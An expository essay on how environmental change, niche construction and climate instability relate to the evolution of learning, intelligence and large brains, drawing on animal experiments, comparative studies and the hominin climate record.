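An animal's traits can change which traits would suit it best. The sea lion, for example, descends from a land carnivore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each long stretch of time selection closes half the gap between the webbing on its feet and the amount that would best suit its way of life. If the best amount is always 10, the webbing goes 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and levels off at 10. But an animal with better webbing can spend more time in the water, which raises the best amount. If each unit of webbing raises it by half a unit, the webbing goes 0, 5, 8.75, 11.6 and levels off at 20. If each unit raises it by a whole unit, the gap stays at 10 and the webbing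 grows by 5 every time until something else stops it. Lewontin had this process in mind when he wrote that an organism evolves to solve a problem it has set itself and so changes the problem slightly. Niche Construction's *Moving away from misleading metaphors*, a page by researchers who took up his ideas, repeats his comparison of evolution to walking on a trampoline.

Lewontin went too far when he concluded that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. He confused altering a thing with making it relevant. A thrush breaks snail shells on stones, while a woodpecker in the same wood ignores them, so the stones matter only to the thrush. But the woodpecker has not altered the stones. Likewise, bacteria are so small that gravity hardly affects them, but they have not altered gravity. Canal builders do alter their environment, because they move earth.

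His examples also count against treating environmental change as the mark of intelligence. By his own account, the most powerful change organisms have ever made was filling the air with oxygen over two billion years. They did this through photosynthesis, which involves no thought.

### Earthworms and yam fields

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed Lewontin's idea into niche construction theory. They define a niche as the sum of the selection pressures on a population, rather than the conditions in which a species can live, so anything organisms do that changes those pressures counts as niche construction.

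Earthworms, a favourite example, descend from freshwater animals. Niche Construction's *Multiple routes to adaptation* explains that they still produce large amounts of dilute urine, which ought to dry them out on land. They survive by working the soil so that they can draw water from it more easily. The worked soil outlasts them, so their offspring inherit it along with their genes. A freshwater body is good enough in this soil, which reduces the pressure to evolve one suited to dry land. Selection can instead favour better soil-working, which changes the soil further.

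A well-known human case follows the same steps, with a worse result. Farmers in parts of West Africa cleared forest to grow yams. Rain then collected in pools on the open ground, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. Later generations inherited both the fields and the mosquitoes. More malaria meant stronger selection for the sickle-cell gene, which protects people who have one copy but causes a serious disease in people who have two. The farmers made the land better for growing food, as they intended, but without planning to, they also created a health problem to which their descendants partly adapted genetically.

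So niche construction is broader than making the environment fit. It includes changes that harm the organisms responsible, such as the white pine's shade.

### Whether building is a separate route

Supporters of niche construction theory claim that niche construction is a second way, besides natural selection, for evolution to match organisms to their environments. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reject this. They defend the evolutionary biologist George Williams's principle that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa." They agree that organisms change their surroundings, and note that Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms do so, but they deny that this is an alternative to ordinary adaptation.

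Natural selection accumulates small improvements in organisms. No comparable process makes landscapes suit beavers better. Dams suit beavers because beavers that built them left more descendants, so dam-building is an evolved adaptation like fur. Fromhage and Houston imagine people filling the countryside with ready-made dams. Building would then bring beavers no advantage, and if it reduced their survival or reproduction at all, selection would gradually remove the ability. In the evolutionary sense, then, beavers are adapted to streams without dams. In the same way, a cheetah's speed would be useless if someone regularly supplied it with dead antelope.

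This argument is convincing for beavers but applies less neatly to canals. Natural selection gave people brains that can plan, but it did not select them for digging canals. Canals improve because engineers compare designs, often before anyone digs. Richerson and colleagues distinguish agentic forces in cultural evolution, in which someone's decisions play an active part, from blind ones. Selection was blind if Polynesian voyagers with worse boats drowned while those with better boats lived to teach their methods, and agentic if a boatbuilder tried two hulls and kept the faster one. Deliberate building therefore has a source of direction besides natural selection, even though natural selection produced the builders.

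### A ratchet on one planet

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, apply this feedback to all of human history. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans dominate the Earth's ecosystems. The three researchers hypothesize that groups with better shared methods of controlling the environment, from cooperative hunting and fire to irrigation canals and fossil fuels, grew and displaced or influenced other groups. Larger groups could then develop more powerful methods. The paper's figures put the largest city at about 1,000 people early in the history of farming, a million at the start of the industrial revolution and 25 million today.

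They think that methods of extraction usually come first and restraint later. Whaling ships let societies expand, whale numbers fell, and only then did countries negotiate limits on whaling. Restraint also tends to work best within a single society, which is why fines for pollution are more common inside countries than between them. If competition between groups is what produces good shared rules, then rules to protect the global climate would have to come from competition between planet-sized societies, and there is only one planet. Meanwhile, competition among the existing groups rewards whoever extracts the most.

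Waring and colleagues call the theory new and untested, and the evidence is thin in places. They show that countries with higher human development emit more carbon per person and that companies with more revenue emit more in total, and infer that selection probably favours emissions. But these correlations don't show that high emitters spread or that others copy them because of their emissions. They also concede that models of this process leave out foresight. The Montreal Protocol, which they mention, counts against a strong version of their argument, since governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone without any competition between planets. But fossil fuels are harder to replace than those chemicals were, so this one success isn't conclusive. Richerson and colleagues, who also think that cultural evolution has made humans unsustainable, put more weight on deliberate policy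 as the solution.

The history is poor evidence that environmental control and individual intelligence are the same thing. As the largest city grew 25,000-fold, the stock of inherited techniques and the number of people cooperating also grew, but human brains did not. The history does suggest that a group can be very good at changing its surroundings to suit its present aims and still end up in surroundings that suit it badly.

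### What the wider definition leaves out

Defenders of the adaptation definition can reply, as Sternberg and Wang do, that changing the environment is adaptation too. This lets them count more than one way of dealing with the cold as intelligent. It also suits the way people build, since builders have to adapt their plans to existing conditions. For example, someone digging a canal has to learn the slope of the land and fit the plan to it, because water runs downhill.

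The wider definition still excludes failure to cope and changes that bring no better fit, like the mosquito pools, but it includes the beaver's dam and the earthworm's soil. To exclude those, a defender has to add that the change must draw on the individual's own experience, as Wang does, or that the builder must be able to vary the product, as Bergson did. These added conditions then distinguish intelligence more than adaptation does.

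Widening the definition also changes what sets the standard. The climate determines the cold people have to get used to, but they choose the temperature when they heat a house. "Fit" then means roughly that the surroundings serve the builder's purposes, which brings the adaptation definition very close to the goal definition. The two would still disagree mainly about machines that succeed widely without learning, such as a more versatile version of the factory-made harbour pilot.

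## When a changing environment favours learning

Beavers can build dams largely by instinct because running water has behaved the same way for as long as beavers have existed. Where conditions vary, an inborn response will sometimes be wrong, and an animal that can find out what it is facing ought to do better. Spencer believed something like this in 1855. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) turned the idea into his environmental complexity thesis, according to which the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with the complexity of its surroundings.

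Here, an environment is complex if it can be in many different states that call for different responses, so its complexity also depends on the animal. Day and night are very different for an owl but much the same for a blind cave fish. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, note that a complex environment doesn't always require cognition. A poisonous animal has a defence against predators it never notices, although it has to keep making the poison when none are near.

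Cognition also covers much more than learning. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon finds support for the thesis in bacteria. Microbiologists already use the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome to gauge how complex its surroundings are, though Lyon warns that the number is not always a good guide to how complex its behaviour is. But a creature can react to many things without learning, so the thesis could be right about cognition in general and still leave open whether change favours learning.

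### Fixed choices and learned ones

*Adaptive plasticity* (1996), a later chapter of Godfrey-Smith's book, asks when an organism should act on imperfect information and when it should ignore it and always do the same thing. In a very simple model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two foods, and a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An animal with an inborn preference is right with probability p. An animal that learns is right with probability q, but learning reduces its average payoff by c because of the energy, time and early mistakes involved. Learning is better only if q − c is greater than p.

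| Conditions | p | q | c | Learner gets (q − c) | Inborn preference gets (p) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, and experience is a good guide | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Learning |
| Very stable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Inborn preference |
| Variable, and experience misleads | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Inborn preference |

In the last two cases, learning would be at a disadvantage even if it carried no penalty. In the first, it would no longer have an advantage once the penalty reached 0.2.

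Change lowers p, because an inborn preference is wrong more often, but it can also lower q. Suppose that p is 0.9 and q is 0.95 in a calm environment, and that upheaval reduces them to 0.6 and 0.65. If learning takes 0.1 off the learner's score, the learner scores 0.85 against 0.9 for the inborn preference before the upheaval, and 0.55 against 0.6 after it. The learner's disadvantage is 0.05 in both cases, even though the environment has become far less stable.

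David Stephens, who studies animal behaviour, explained in 1991 why p and q can differ. His model separates predictability between generations, which determines how well an inborn preference works, from predictability within a lifetime, which determines how well learning from experience works. For example, an animal might live for one summer and eat berries, of which either the red or the blue are poisonous.

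Learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly constant within each individual's life. If the safe berry colour varies from summer to summer but never changes within one, an inborn preference is right about half the time, while an animal that can learn needs only one bad berry to find out which colour is safe. If the safe colour also changes every day, what the animal learned yesterday doesn't help it today. And if red has been safe for thousands of generations, an animal born with a taste for red avoids even the first bad berry.

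This agrees with Wang's view that intelligence has the advantage where conditions change, but not too fast. It also explains why his kind of adaptive program, when choosing whether to send a courier's van over a bridge or through a tunnel, did better when the roadworks lasted longer. Phrases like "a changing environment" are therefore almost useless without a timescale, since a two-year drought covers the whole lives of many mice, while an elephant may live through several.

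### Thirty generations of flies

In 2009 Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested these ideas on fruit flies. The flies could lay their eggs on either of two fruit-flavoured foods. Beforehand they could sample both flavours, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The experimenters then bred the next generation from eggs laid on one of the flavours, so a fly that had laid on the other left no descendants.

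Over 30 generations, Dunlap and Stephens separately varied how consistently the same flavour was the right one and how reliably the bitter taste indicated which flavour was right. These are p and q in the simple model. Only some kinds of change favoured learning. The flies evolved to learn better when the right flavour kept changing and the bitter taste was a reliable guide, but selection worked against learning when the right flavour was predictable and the bitter taste was a poor guide.

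This is much better evidence than Spencer's comparison of land animals with sea animals. Species differ in many ways besides how variable their surroundings are, whereas these populations started out alike and the experimenters controlled the change. Choosing between two flavours in a laboratory is a small part of what learning can do, but flies also learn this way in more natural conditions. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, flies in a greenhouse were more drawn to the smell of apple if their apple-flavoured food had been palatable and their orange-flavoured food had not. The effect was about as large as in small boxes where the flies couldn't fly.

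Selection can also shape what an animal learns. *Origins of Knowledge* describes a later experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of flies. They found that the reliability of an association in a population's past affected how well its flies learned. Rats show a similar bias. They easily connect a taste with sickness, or a light and a noise with an electric shock, but they are slow to connect a taste with a shock, or a light and a noise with sickness. So the right kind of change may produce an animal that is good at learning one thing but not intelligent in general.

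### What learning costs

Learning can harm an animal even when experience doesn't mislead it, which helps explain why selection sometimes works against learning. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn, and reported in 2003 that the larvae of the better learners competed less well for scarce food than those of ordinary flies. This disadvantage came with the ability, whether or not a larva had anything to learn. In 2005 they found that using the ability could also be harmful, as flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner when deprived of water.

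The drawbacks of learning aren't always so clear. In *What are the costs of learning?*, researchers bred a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, to learn quickly. After ten generations, the wasps were fast learners, and their brains were no larger than those of ordinary wasps. The researchers compared traits including lifespan, fat reserves, body size and number of eggs, and found only modest drawbacks. A review, *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioral differences?*, adds two drawbacks that such measurements miss: the time an animal spends gathering information and the risk of meeting a predator while doing it. It also mentions grasshoppers that grew faster if they were better learners, so the benefits can exceed the drawbacks.

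Some mistakes do more harm than others, which the simple model ignores. For a small animal, overlooking a predator is far worse than fleeing from nothing. Turner and colleagues allow for this in a model they explain with jellyfish. A jellyfish that can't sense predators may survive by swimming briskly all the time. One that detects them by touch can save energy by slowing down when it seems safe, but it will sometimes miss a predator. Sensing is worthwhile only if the energy saved outweighs the harm from missed predators plus the upkeep of the sensors. That upkeep can be considerable. A blowfly's retina, for example, uses 8% of the fly's energy.

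As an invented example, suppose a predator is near on one occasion in ten, and the jellyfish loses 1 point by fleeing needlessly and 50 points by missing a predator. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, whether or not a predator is there. Compared with swimming constantly, following the sensor saves an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 points per occasion by letting the jellyfish rest when it is safe, but loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1 point through missed predators. The jellyfish would do better to ignore the sensor and keep swimming.

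If the same sensor triggers flight at a much fainter touch, it misses only 5% of predators but lets the jellyfish rest on only half of the safe occasions. The jellyfish saves 0.45 and loses 0.25, a net gain of 0.2 before subtracting the sensor's upkeep. It makes the right choice only about 55% of the time, down from 80%, but it is better off. Turner and colleagues conclude that cognition can still evolve in a fairly regular environment where one danger matters more than anything else, but that such an environment restricts which forms of cognition can get started. Their model leaves out learning, but the same arithmetic should apply to learning too, so q can't simply be the share of choices that a learner gets right.

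### Environments that mislead

Much of the complexity an animal faces comes from other organisms, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny made them central to his version of the theory. In *Thought in a hostile world* (Sterelny, 2003), he argues that thought is a response to threat, and that enemies and competitors cause physical harm and also make the world harder to know by hiding and deceiving.

*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out Sterelny's theory step by step, starting with an animal that responds to a single cue in a single way, like a cockroach that runs from a puff of air. This response takes few resources and works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where the cue reliably goes with whatever matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, the same cue can go with several different conditions. The environment is hostile if other organisms cause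 the confusion because they benefit from it. For example, some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular pattern of flashes, and predators produce the same pattern to attract prey.

Deception lowers q, so it can make an animal rely less on information instead of more. Sterelny predicts that selection will favour finer discrimination, provided that it brings a net benefit and the means are available. An animal can discriminate better by combining several cues. Reed warblers, which risk raising a cuckoo's chick, take account of an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. If three independent cues are each right 80% of the time, going with the majority is right almost 90% of the time. In the simple model, the two extra cues are worth having if they add less than about 0.1 to the cost. They help much less if the cuckoo's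 egg is convincing enough to make all three cues wrong at once.

An animal can also develop more than one response to what it detects. In Sterelny's example, a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. An animal that combines varied responses with the use of several cues has what he calls a decoupled representation, an inner state that tracks something in the world without being tied to any particular action. He regards such states as similar to beliefs.

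Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that varied responses are enough. The monkey might have a separate fixed response to an eagle that is close by, at some distance or far away. He suggests asking instead whether the animal uses the same information differently depending on what it wants. An animal that recognises a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. Frogs seem to fail this test, because they use separate visual information to catch prey and to avoid obstacles. Rats probably pass, since they can learn that a lever produces food and then press it only when hungry.

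Papineau's test seems the better one, and it affects how much deception can explain. Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations might have appeared only when great apes began keeping track of one another's minds. If rats have them too, these representations are probably much older. An animal with several needs can use them even if nothing is trying to deceive it, so hostile environments may have refined decoupled representations that first evolved for other reasons.

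### The puzzle of novelty

Cuckoos have been deceiving reed warblers for many generations, so selection has had time to work on the warblers' defences. Selection has had no time to adapt a species to something entirely new. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that this makes human intelligence very puzzling. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a particular set of problems that a species has faced repeatedly, from improvisational intelligence, which can exploit new or temporary conditions.

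Human colour vision shows the strengths and limits of dedicated intelligence. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although at sunset it reflects more red light than yellow. The visual system evolved to correct for this difference because daylight has always varied in this way. It can't correct for the sodium lamps in some car parks, which make red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown, because our ancestors never encountered such light.

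!Kung San hunters in southern Africa poison their arrows with one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. No inborn rule could cover this, because many people don't hunt, many hunters don't use arrows, and most of the world doesn't have the beetle. Yet natural selection produced the hunters' brains. Any mind has to apply general rules to kinds of situation, and selection can build rules only for kinds that have recurred. Cosmides and Tooby ask how selection could have produced a brain that takes advantage of conditions peculiar to one time and place.

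They doubt that selection simply favoured an all-purpose ability to reason, because they think such an ability would be too weak by itself. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of options at each step. A ten-step plan with five options at each step has nearly 10 million versions, and one with twenty options at each step has about 10 trillion. Specialised knowledge helps by ruling out most of them before the search begins. This may also explain why improvisation is so rare among animals, although almost any animal would benefit from it.

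The fly experiments solve an easier version of the puzzle. No fly could inherit the knowledge of which flavour would be right in its own generation, but remembering which flavour had been bitter remained useful across generations, so selection could act on that ability. A species can thus evolve to deal with facts that are new to each individual. But fruit flavours and bitter tastes were not new to fruit flies as a species. Cosmides and Tooby define novelty by the history of the species, so by their definition this kind of learning is still dedicated intelligence.

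They offer a partial solution and say that nobody has a complete one. A mind with many specialised abilities can treat a new situation as a new combination of familiar elements. The hunter doesn't need an inborn concept of poisoned arrows if he already understands living things, projectiles and prey. A hundred familiar elements can form 161,700 groups of three, so a large but finite stock of concepts can fit a vast number of new situations.

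A mind that uses local facts also has to remember where they hold. "The mushrooms are edible" is useful on this hill and may be deadly three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that people attach tags to information, such as "here", "last summer" or "Bo believes that". If someone has stolen Bo's arrows from the camp, knowing that Bo believes they are still there helps predict where he will go, but doesn't help anyone find them. Without such tags, a single false belief could corrupt a whole chain of inferences. Keeping track of them is another burden of intelligence, and it grows with the amount a mind knows.

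The solution implies that people should get stuck when the elements themselves are new, and Cosmides and Tooby think they do. Quantum physics may be an example, because its particles behave like nothing our ancestors handled and even experts find them hard to picture. But physicists use the theory successfully, with mathematics that took many people centuries to develop. And since almost anything can be described as a combination of familiar parts, the idea is hard to test. *General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) gives a related answer, that general intelligence evolved to deal with abstract relations that keep recurring, not with novelty as such. "Too heavy for one person to lift", for example, can be true of a log, a carcass or a piano.

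### Whether intelligence evolved for novelty

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa (2004), in *General intelligence as a domain-specific adaptation*, argued that novelty was itself one of the recurring problems human ancestors faced. On his account, they lived in mostly stable conditions, and inborn abilities dealt with most of what happened. Occasionally something new happened, such as lightning setting fire to a tree near the camp or a flash flood cutting someone off from the rest of the band. He thought general intelligence evolved to solve these occasional problems and matters so much today because almost everything about modern life is evolutionarily new.

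Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, reply that Kanazawa misunderstood what general intelligence, or g, is. Psychologists introduced the term to explain why, across a group of people, those who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and numerical ones. So g is a dimension along which people differ, and nobody could have discovered it by studying one person. Kanazawa treats it as a mechanism inside each person, like the heart.

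Borsboom and Dolan illustrate the mistake with birth weight. Differences in birth weight might help explain why some people are healthier, more athletic and more likely to survive than others. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still infer a hidden factor behind these differences. But it would be wrong to conclude that each person contains a birth-weight organ that produces health and athletic ability. In the same way, g could be real without being something that solves problems. They conclude that Kanazawa's theory cannot be both correct and about g.

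A theory of how g evolved would have to explain why people differ, and why someone who is good at one kind of test tends to be good at the others. The differences might be random variation with no function, as may be true of height, or they might be useful in themselves. Borsboom and Dolan mention the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's suggestion that intelligence, strength and facial symmetry all reflect a person's general biological fitness, so that someone choosing a mate can judge that fitness by any of them. They don't endorse this, but it is at least the kind of explanation that a theory of g needs.

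Borsboom and Dolan's objection is decisive against Kanazawa's use of test results, because those results measure differences between people, not a mechanism for handling novelty. It doesn't show that no such mechanism exists. Borsboom and Dolan say Kanazawa's supporters could argue that people have one and that it works better in some people than in others, much as differences between eyes explain differences in eyesight. The supporters would then need separate evidence for the mechanism. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues later rejected a restatement of the theory, disputing both that g is an adaptation and that it is adapted to novelty.

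Kanazawa's examples are also poor. Fires and floods are old dangers, so selection could have acted on how people's ancestors responded to them. If he counted each fire as new because its place, fuel and wind direction were new, he would have to count every lion as new too, along with everything else that happens. Stern and Wang face the same difficulty when they define intelligence by how people or machines handle what is new.

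Kanazawa's account also depends on the assumption that human ancestors lived in a stable world with only occasional surprises. Richard Potts, the palaeoanthropologist who proposed variability selection, thinks that instability itself shaped their evolution.

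## Whether unstable conditions explain large brains

If instability enlarged the human brain, large brains should also help other animals cope with instability, which biologists can test in living species. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, variable and unpredictable environments favour large brains because an animal that can change its behaviour quickly suffers less when conditions change. For example, a bird that tries other food when ice covers its usual food may survive the winter.

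The hypothesis claims both that large brains protect animals against change and that they evolved because of that protection. The first claim could be true without the second, since large brains could have evolved for another reason and still protect animals against change.

"Large" here means large for the size of the body, since bigger animals have bigger brains. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, worked out the usual relation between brain and body size from 2,062 bird species. By their equation, a 500-gram bird should have a brain of about 3.3 grams, but a crow of that weight has more than twice as much. Relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but biologists can measure it in species whose intelligence nobody has tested.

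### Birds in new places

The ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues studied 645 cases in which people had released birds far from their native range, involving 195 species, to see which species established themselves. Those with larger brains for their body size were more likely to succeed, even after the researchers accounted for how much effort people had put into each introduction. They also found signs that the advantage came from inventiveness, measured by how often naturalists had seen a species try new foods or new ways of feeding.

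The pattern also appears in amphibians and reptiles. *Smart Moves* reports that larger-brained species established themselves more often in six of the seven regions compared. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there was too scarce to support a large brain, which needs a lot of energy.

The idea that large brains help newcomers by making them more inventive is less secure. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* also reports that inventive birds do well in new places, but that inventiveness and brain size were not correlated among 144 introduced species (−0.09 to 0 across three measures of inventiveness). Large brains may help newcomers in some other way, such as by improving their memory for where food is.

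### Large brains came first

Fristoe and colleagues studied how birds cope with variable climates using the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds along the same roads every year. They estimated how much the populations of 126 land species varied from year to year. Populations of small-brained species fluctuated more where temperature or rainfall was more variable, while those of large-brained species stayed fairly steady whether or not the climate was variable.

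This is good evidence for the first claim, though the effect is modest. Brain size, migration, lifespan and the other traits in the model together explained about 22% of the differences between species. The researchers could allow for the effects of crowding in only 27 species, and in those the result was borderline statistically significant.

The second claim is harder to test. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared more than 1,200 species and found larger brains where the productivity of the land varied more over time. But the comparison couldn't show whether birds had evolved large brains after moving to such places or had arrived with them.

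Fristoe and colleagues used a family tree of 1,288 non-migratory bird species to try to determine whether large brains or variable habitats came first. They sorted the species by brain size (small or large) and habitat (stable or variable), then estimated how often lineages had switched between categories. If instability enlarges brains, small-brained lineages should have become large-brained more often in variable habitats. They found no such difference at any cutoff between small and large, and at one cutoff the switch looked more likely in stable habitats. Large-brained lineages were, however, more likely to end up in variable habitats, either because they moved there or because they survived when their habitats became less stable. Parrots, hornbills and bowerbirds seem to have evolved their large brains in habitats that weren't especially variable.

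The method has to infer ancient habitats from where species live now, and it measures only climate and plant growth. Even in a stable climate, a rainforest parrot still has to keep track of which trees are in fruit. Fristoe and colleagues accept this, but they warn that if "variability" includes every such difficulty, the hypothesis will lump together very different kinds of selection. In birds, large brains seem to be useful in unstable climates but to have evolved mostly for other reasons.

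### When a large brain is a burden

Grouse have rather small brains, yet they live all year in cold, changeable places. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* tries to explain this exception. According to WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019), an account of the same research, small-brained birds in such places eat fibrous food that they can find even in a hard winter but need a large gut to digest. They also raise many young each year, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad one. Guts and brains both use a lot of energy, and few animals can support large versions of both. The same conditions can therefore favour two different ways of life, one that relies on a large brain and one that relies on a large gut and many young.

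Large-brained animals mostly cannot breed fast. In one experiment, guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring than those bred for smaller brains. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that the only clear correlate of brain size among marsupials was litter size, with larger-brained marsupials having smaller litters.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, examined how brain size relates to extinction risk today across 474 species. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. Larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and through these with a greater risk of extinction. The researchers found no direct benefit of a large brain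 to offset this risk. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk.

An older wave of extinctions suggests the opposite. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed rapidly and human hunters spread across the globe. The survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of the same body size. Much of that gap comes from differences between groups, such as elephants and giant ground sloths. Accounting for the order each species belongs to reduced the gap to 53%, and using a full family tree reduced it to 14%.

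The two findings can both be right. Small-brained giants may have been the animals that most needed a buffer, and they died out before anyone listed endangered species. A large brain may also help against some dangers but not against the loss of a whole forest, after which the survivors mainly need to breed. Dembitzer and colleagues found no sign that brains had evolved faster in the species that survived, and concluded that large brains had evolved earlier for other reasons and then happened to be useful. Fristoe and colleagues found the same order of events.

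### Drying, swings and pulses

None of this rules out a different history for hominins, the unusual lineage made up of humans and all the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Palaeoanthropologists have proposed several ways the African climate might have shaped hominins, and three of these are easy to confuse.

| Hypothesis | What the climate did | What this favoured |
|---|---|---|
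| Savanna | Africa slowly dried, and grassland replaced forest | Traits suited to open, dry country |
| Variability selection | Swings between wet and dry grew larger over millions of years | Flexibility, instead of a close fit to any one habitat |
| Pulsed climate | Short bursts of extreme swings interrupted the long drying | Different traits at different points in each swing |

The savanna hypothesis was first proposed to explain why hominins came down from the trees and walked upright. But *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a hominin that lived in woodland about 4.4 million years ago, could already walk on two legs. In *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015) treat this as evidence against any theory that explains upright walking purely as an adaptation to open country.

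Potts once accepted the picture of gradual drying, according to Scientific American's *Humans May Be the Most Adaptive Species*, but in 1996 he proposed that the swings mattered more than the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene variant suited to wet country multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in every wet period and by 0.6 in every dry one. The average of the two is 1.05, which suggests growth, but a full cycle multiplies its numbers by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so after ten cycles it is down to about 35% of where it began. A variant that makes its bearers flexible will overtake it just by holding steady. Potts thought that a varied diet, a large brain and a capacity for culture were all traits that provided this flexibility.

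Variability selection works better with climate changes faster than the African cycles, many of which lasted about 20,000 years. The wet half of such a cycle would cover some 400 human generations. If a specialised variant left just 1% more descendants per generation than a flexible one during that time, the ratio of specialised to flexible individuals would grow more than fifty-fold, and the flexible variant might disappear before the drought came. Learning is also most useful when conditions differ between generations but not within a lifetime. With changes this slow, populations would have time to adapt genetically or move with the rain.

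Maslin and colleagues favour the pulsed-climate hypothesis, which ties instability to particular dates. Every 400,000 or 800,000 years, the Earth's orbit is at its most stretched, and a slow wobble in the planet's axis has its greatest effect on tropical rainfall. Each time this happened, deep lakes filled the basins of the East African Rift Valley, sometimes within a few hundred years, and dried up again, four or five times over. The hypothesis covers only the time before about 800,000 years ago, after which stronger ice ages complicated the tropical climate.

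### Lakes and skulls

Hominin brains changed little in size between about 3.2 and 2 million years ago. They then grew, paused and grew again, roughly doubling between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (Shultz and Maslin, 2013) compares this growth with the history of the lakes, using counts of how many of seven major basins held lakes at different times and records of the dust that dry winds blew out to sea.

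Around 1.9 million years ago, when at least five of the seven basins had lakes, *Homo erectus* appeared with a brain about 40% larger than that of *Homo habilis* and more than 80% larger than that of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton "Lucy". But later brain growth in Africa coincided with dry periods and few lakes. Shultz and Maslin suggest that the lakes triggered the initial jump in brain size and that drought drove the smaller increases that followed.

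This history is possible, but it needs a different climatic cause for each part of the growth. The jump may also have been less sudden than it looks. Maslin and colleagues point out that hardly any skulls from between 2.5 and 2 million years ago are complete enough to measure, so there is little fossil evidence from the period when the growth might have started. *Homo erectus* also had a larger body, and Shultz and Maslin didn't correct for body size because estimates of it are so uncertain.

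Earlier lake periods are another problem for the idea that instability drove brain growth. Maslin and colleagues list five between 4.6 and 2.5 million years ago, when hominin brains barely grew. The lakes of 1.9 million years ago were unusually widespread, so they could have spurred brain growth even though the earlier ones didn't. Still, if five periods of instability had little effect on brain size, something besides instability must have been different about the sixth, or about the hominins who lived through it.

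### What the sediment cores show

Since the 2000s, researchers have drilled sediment cores from old lake beds near important fossil sites. Potts's best-known evidence is a core from near Olorgesailie, in southern Kenya, which records a sharp rise in climate variability between about 400,000 and 320,000 years ago. Over the same period, other species replaced about 85% of the mammal species in the area, and people stopped making the heavy hand axes of the Acheulean tradition. By 320,000 years ago they were making the smaller, more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age.

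At Olorgesailie itself, however, erosion has removed the layers from roughly 500,000 to 320,000 years ago. Hand axes appear before the gap and the new tools after it, so nobody can tell whether the tools changed before, during or after the climate upheaval.

Another long record comes from Chew Bahir, a dried-up lake in southern Ethiopia, where drillers brought up two cores about 280 metres long. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* (Foerster, Asrat and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs 620,000 years of climate from them. As the lake shrank and grew saltier, its clay took up more potassium. The researchers divided the amount of potassium by the amount of zirconium, which rivers carry in with sand and silt, to correct for material that had washed into the lake.

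From 620,000 to 275,000 years ago the area was mostly wet and fairly stable, with several abrupt and extreme interruptions. In the second phase, which lasted until about 60,000 years ago, wet and dry periods alternated more strongly, in cycles of roughly 20,000 years, and a drying trend began 210,000 years ago. In the third phase the climate fluctuated faster than at any earlier time in the record. The first Middle Stone Age tools in Ethiopia, from Gademotta, are about 279,000 years old, close to the start of the second phase. The oldest *Homo sapiens* fossil in eastern Africa, Omo I, dates from that phase.

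Besides variability selection, Foerster and colleagues suggest that sudden droughts split hominins into small groups that became different from one another in isolation, and that later wet periods brought the groups back into contact, so that genes and techniques could spread. This explanation relies largely on geography and doesn't require hominins to have become more flexible. They add that some climate changes took less than 1,000 years, too fast for a slow-breeding species to adapt through genes alone. Where people couldn't move away, the survivors probably got by through learning from one another.

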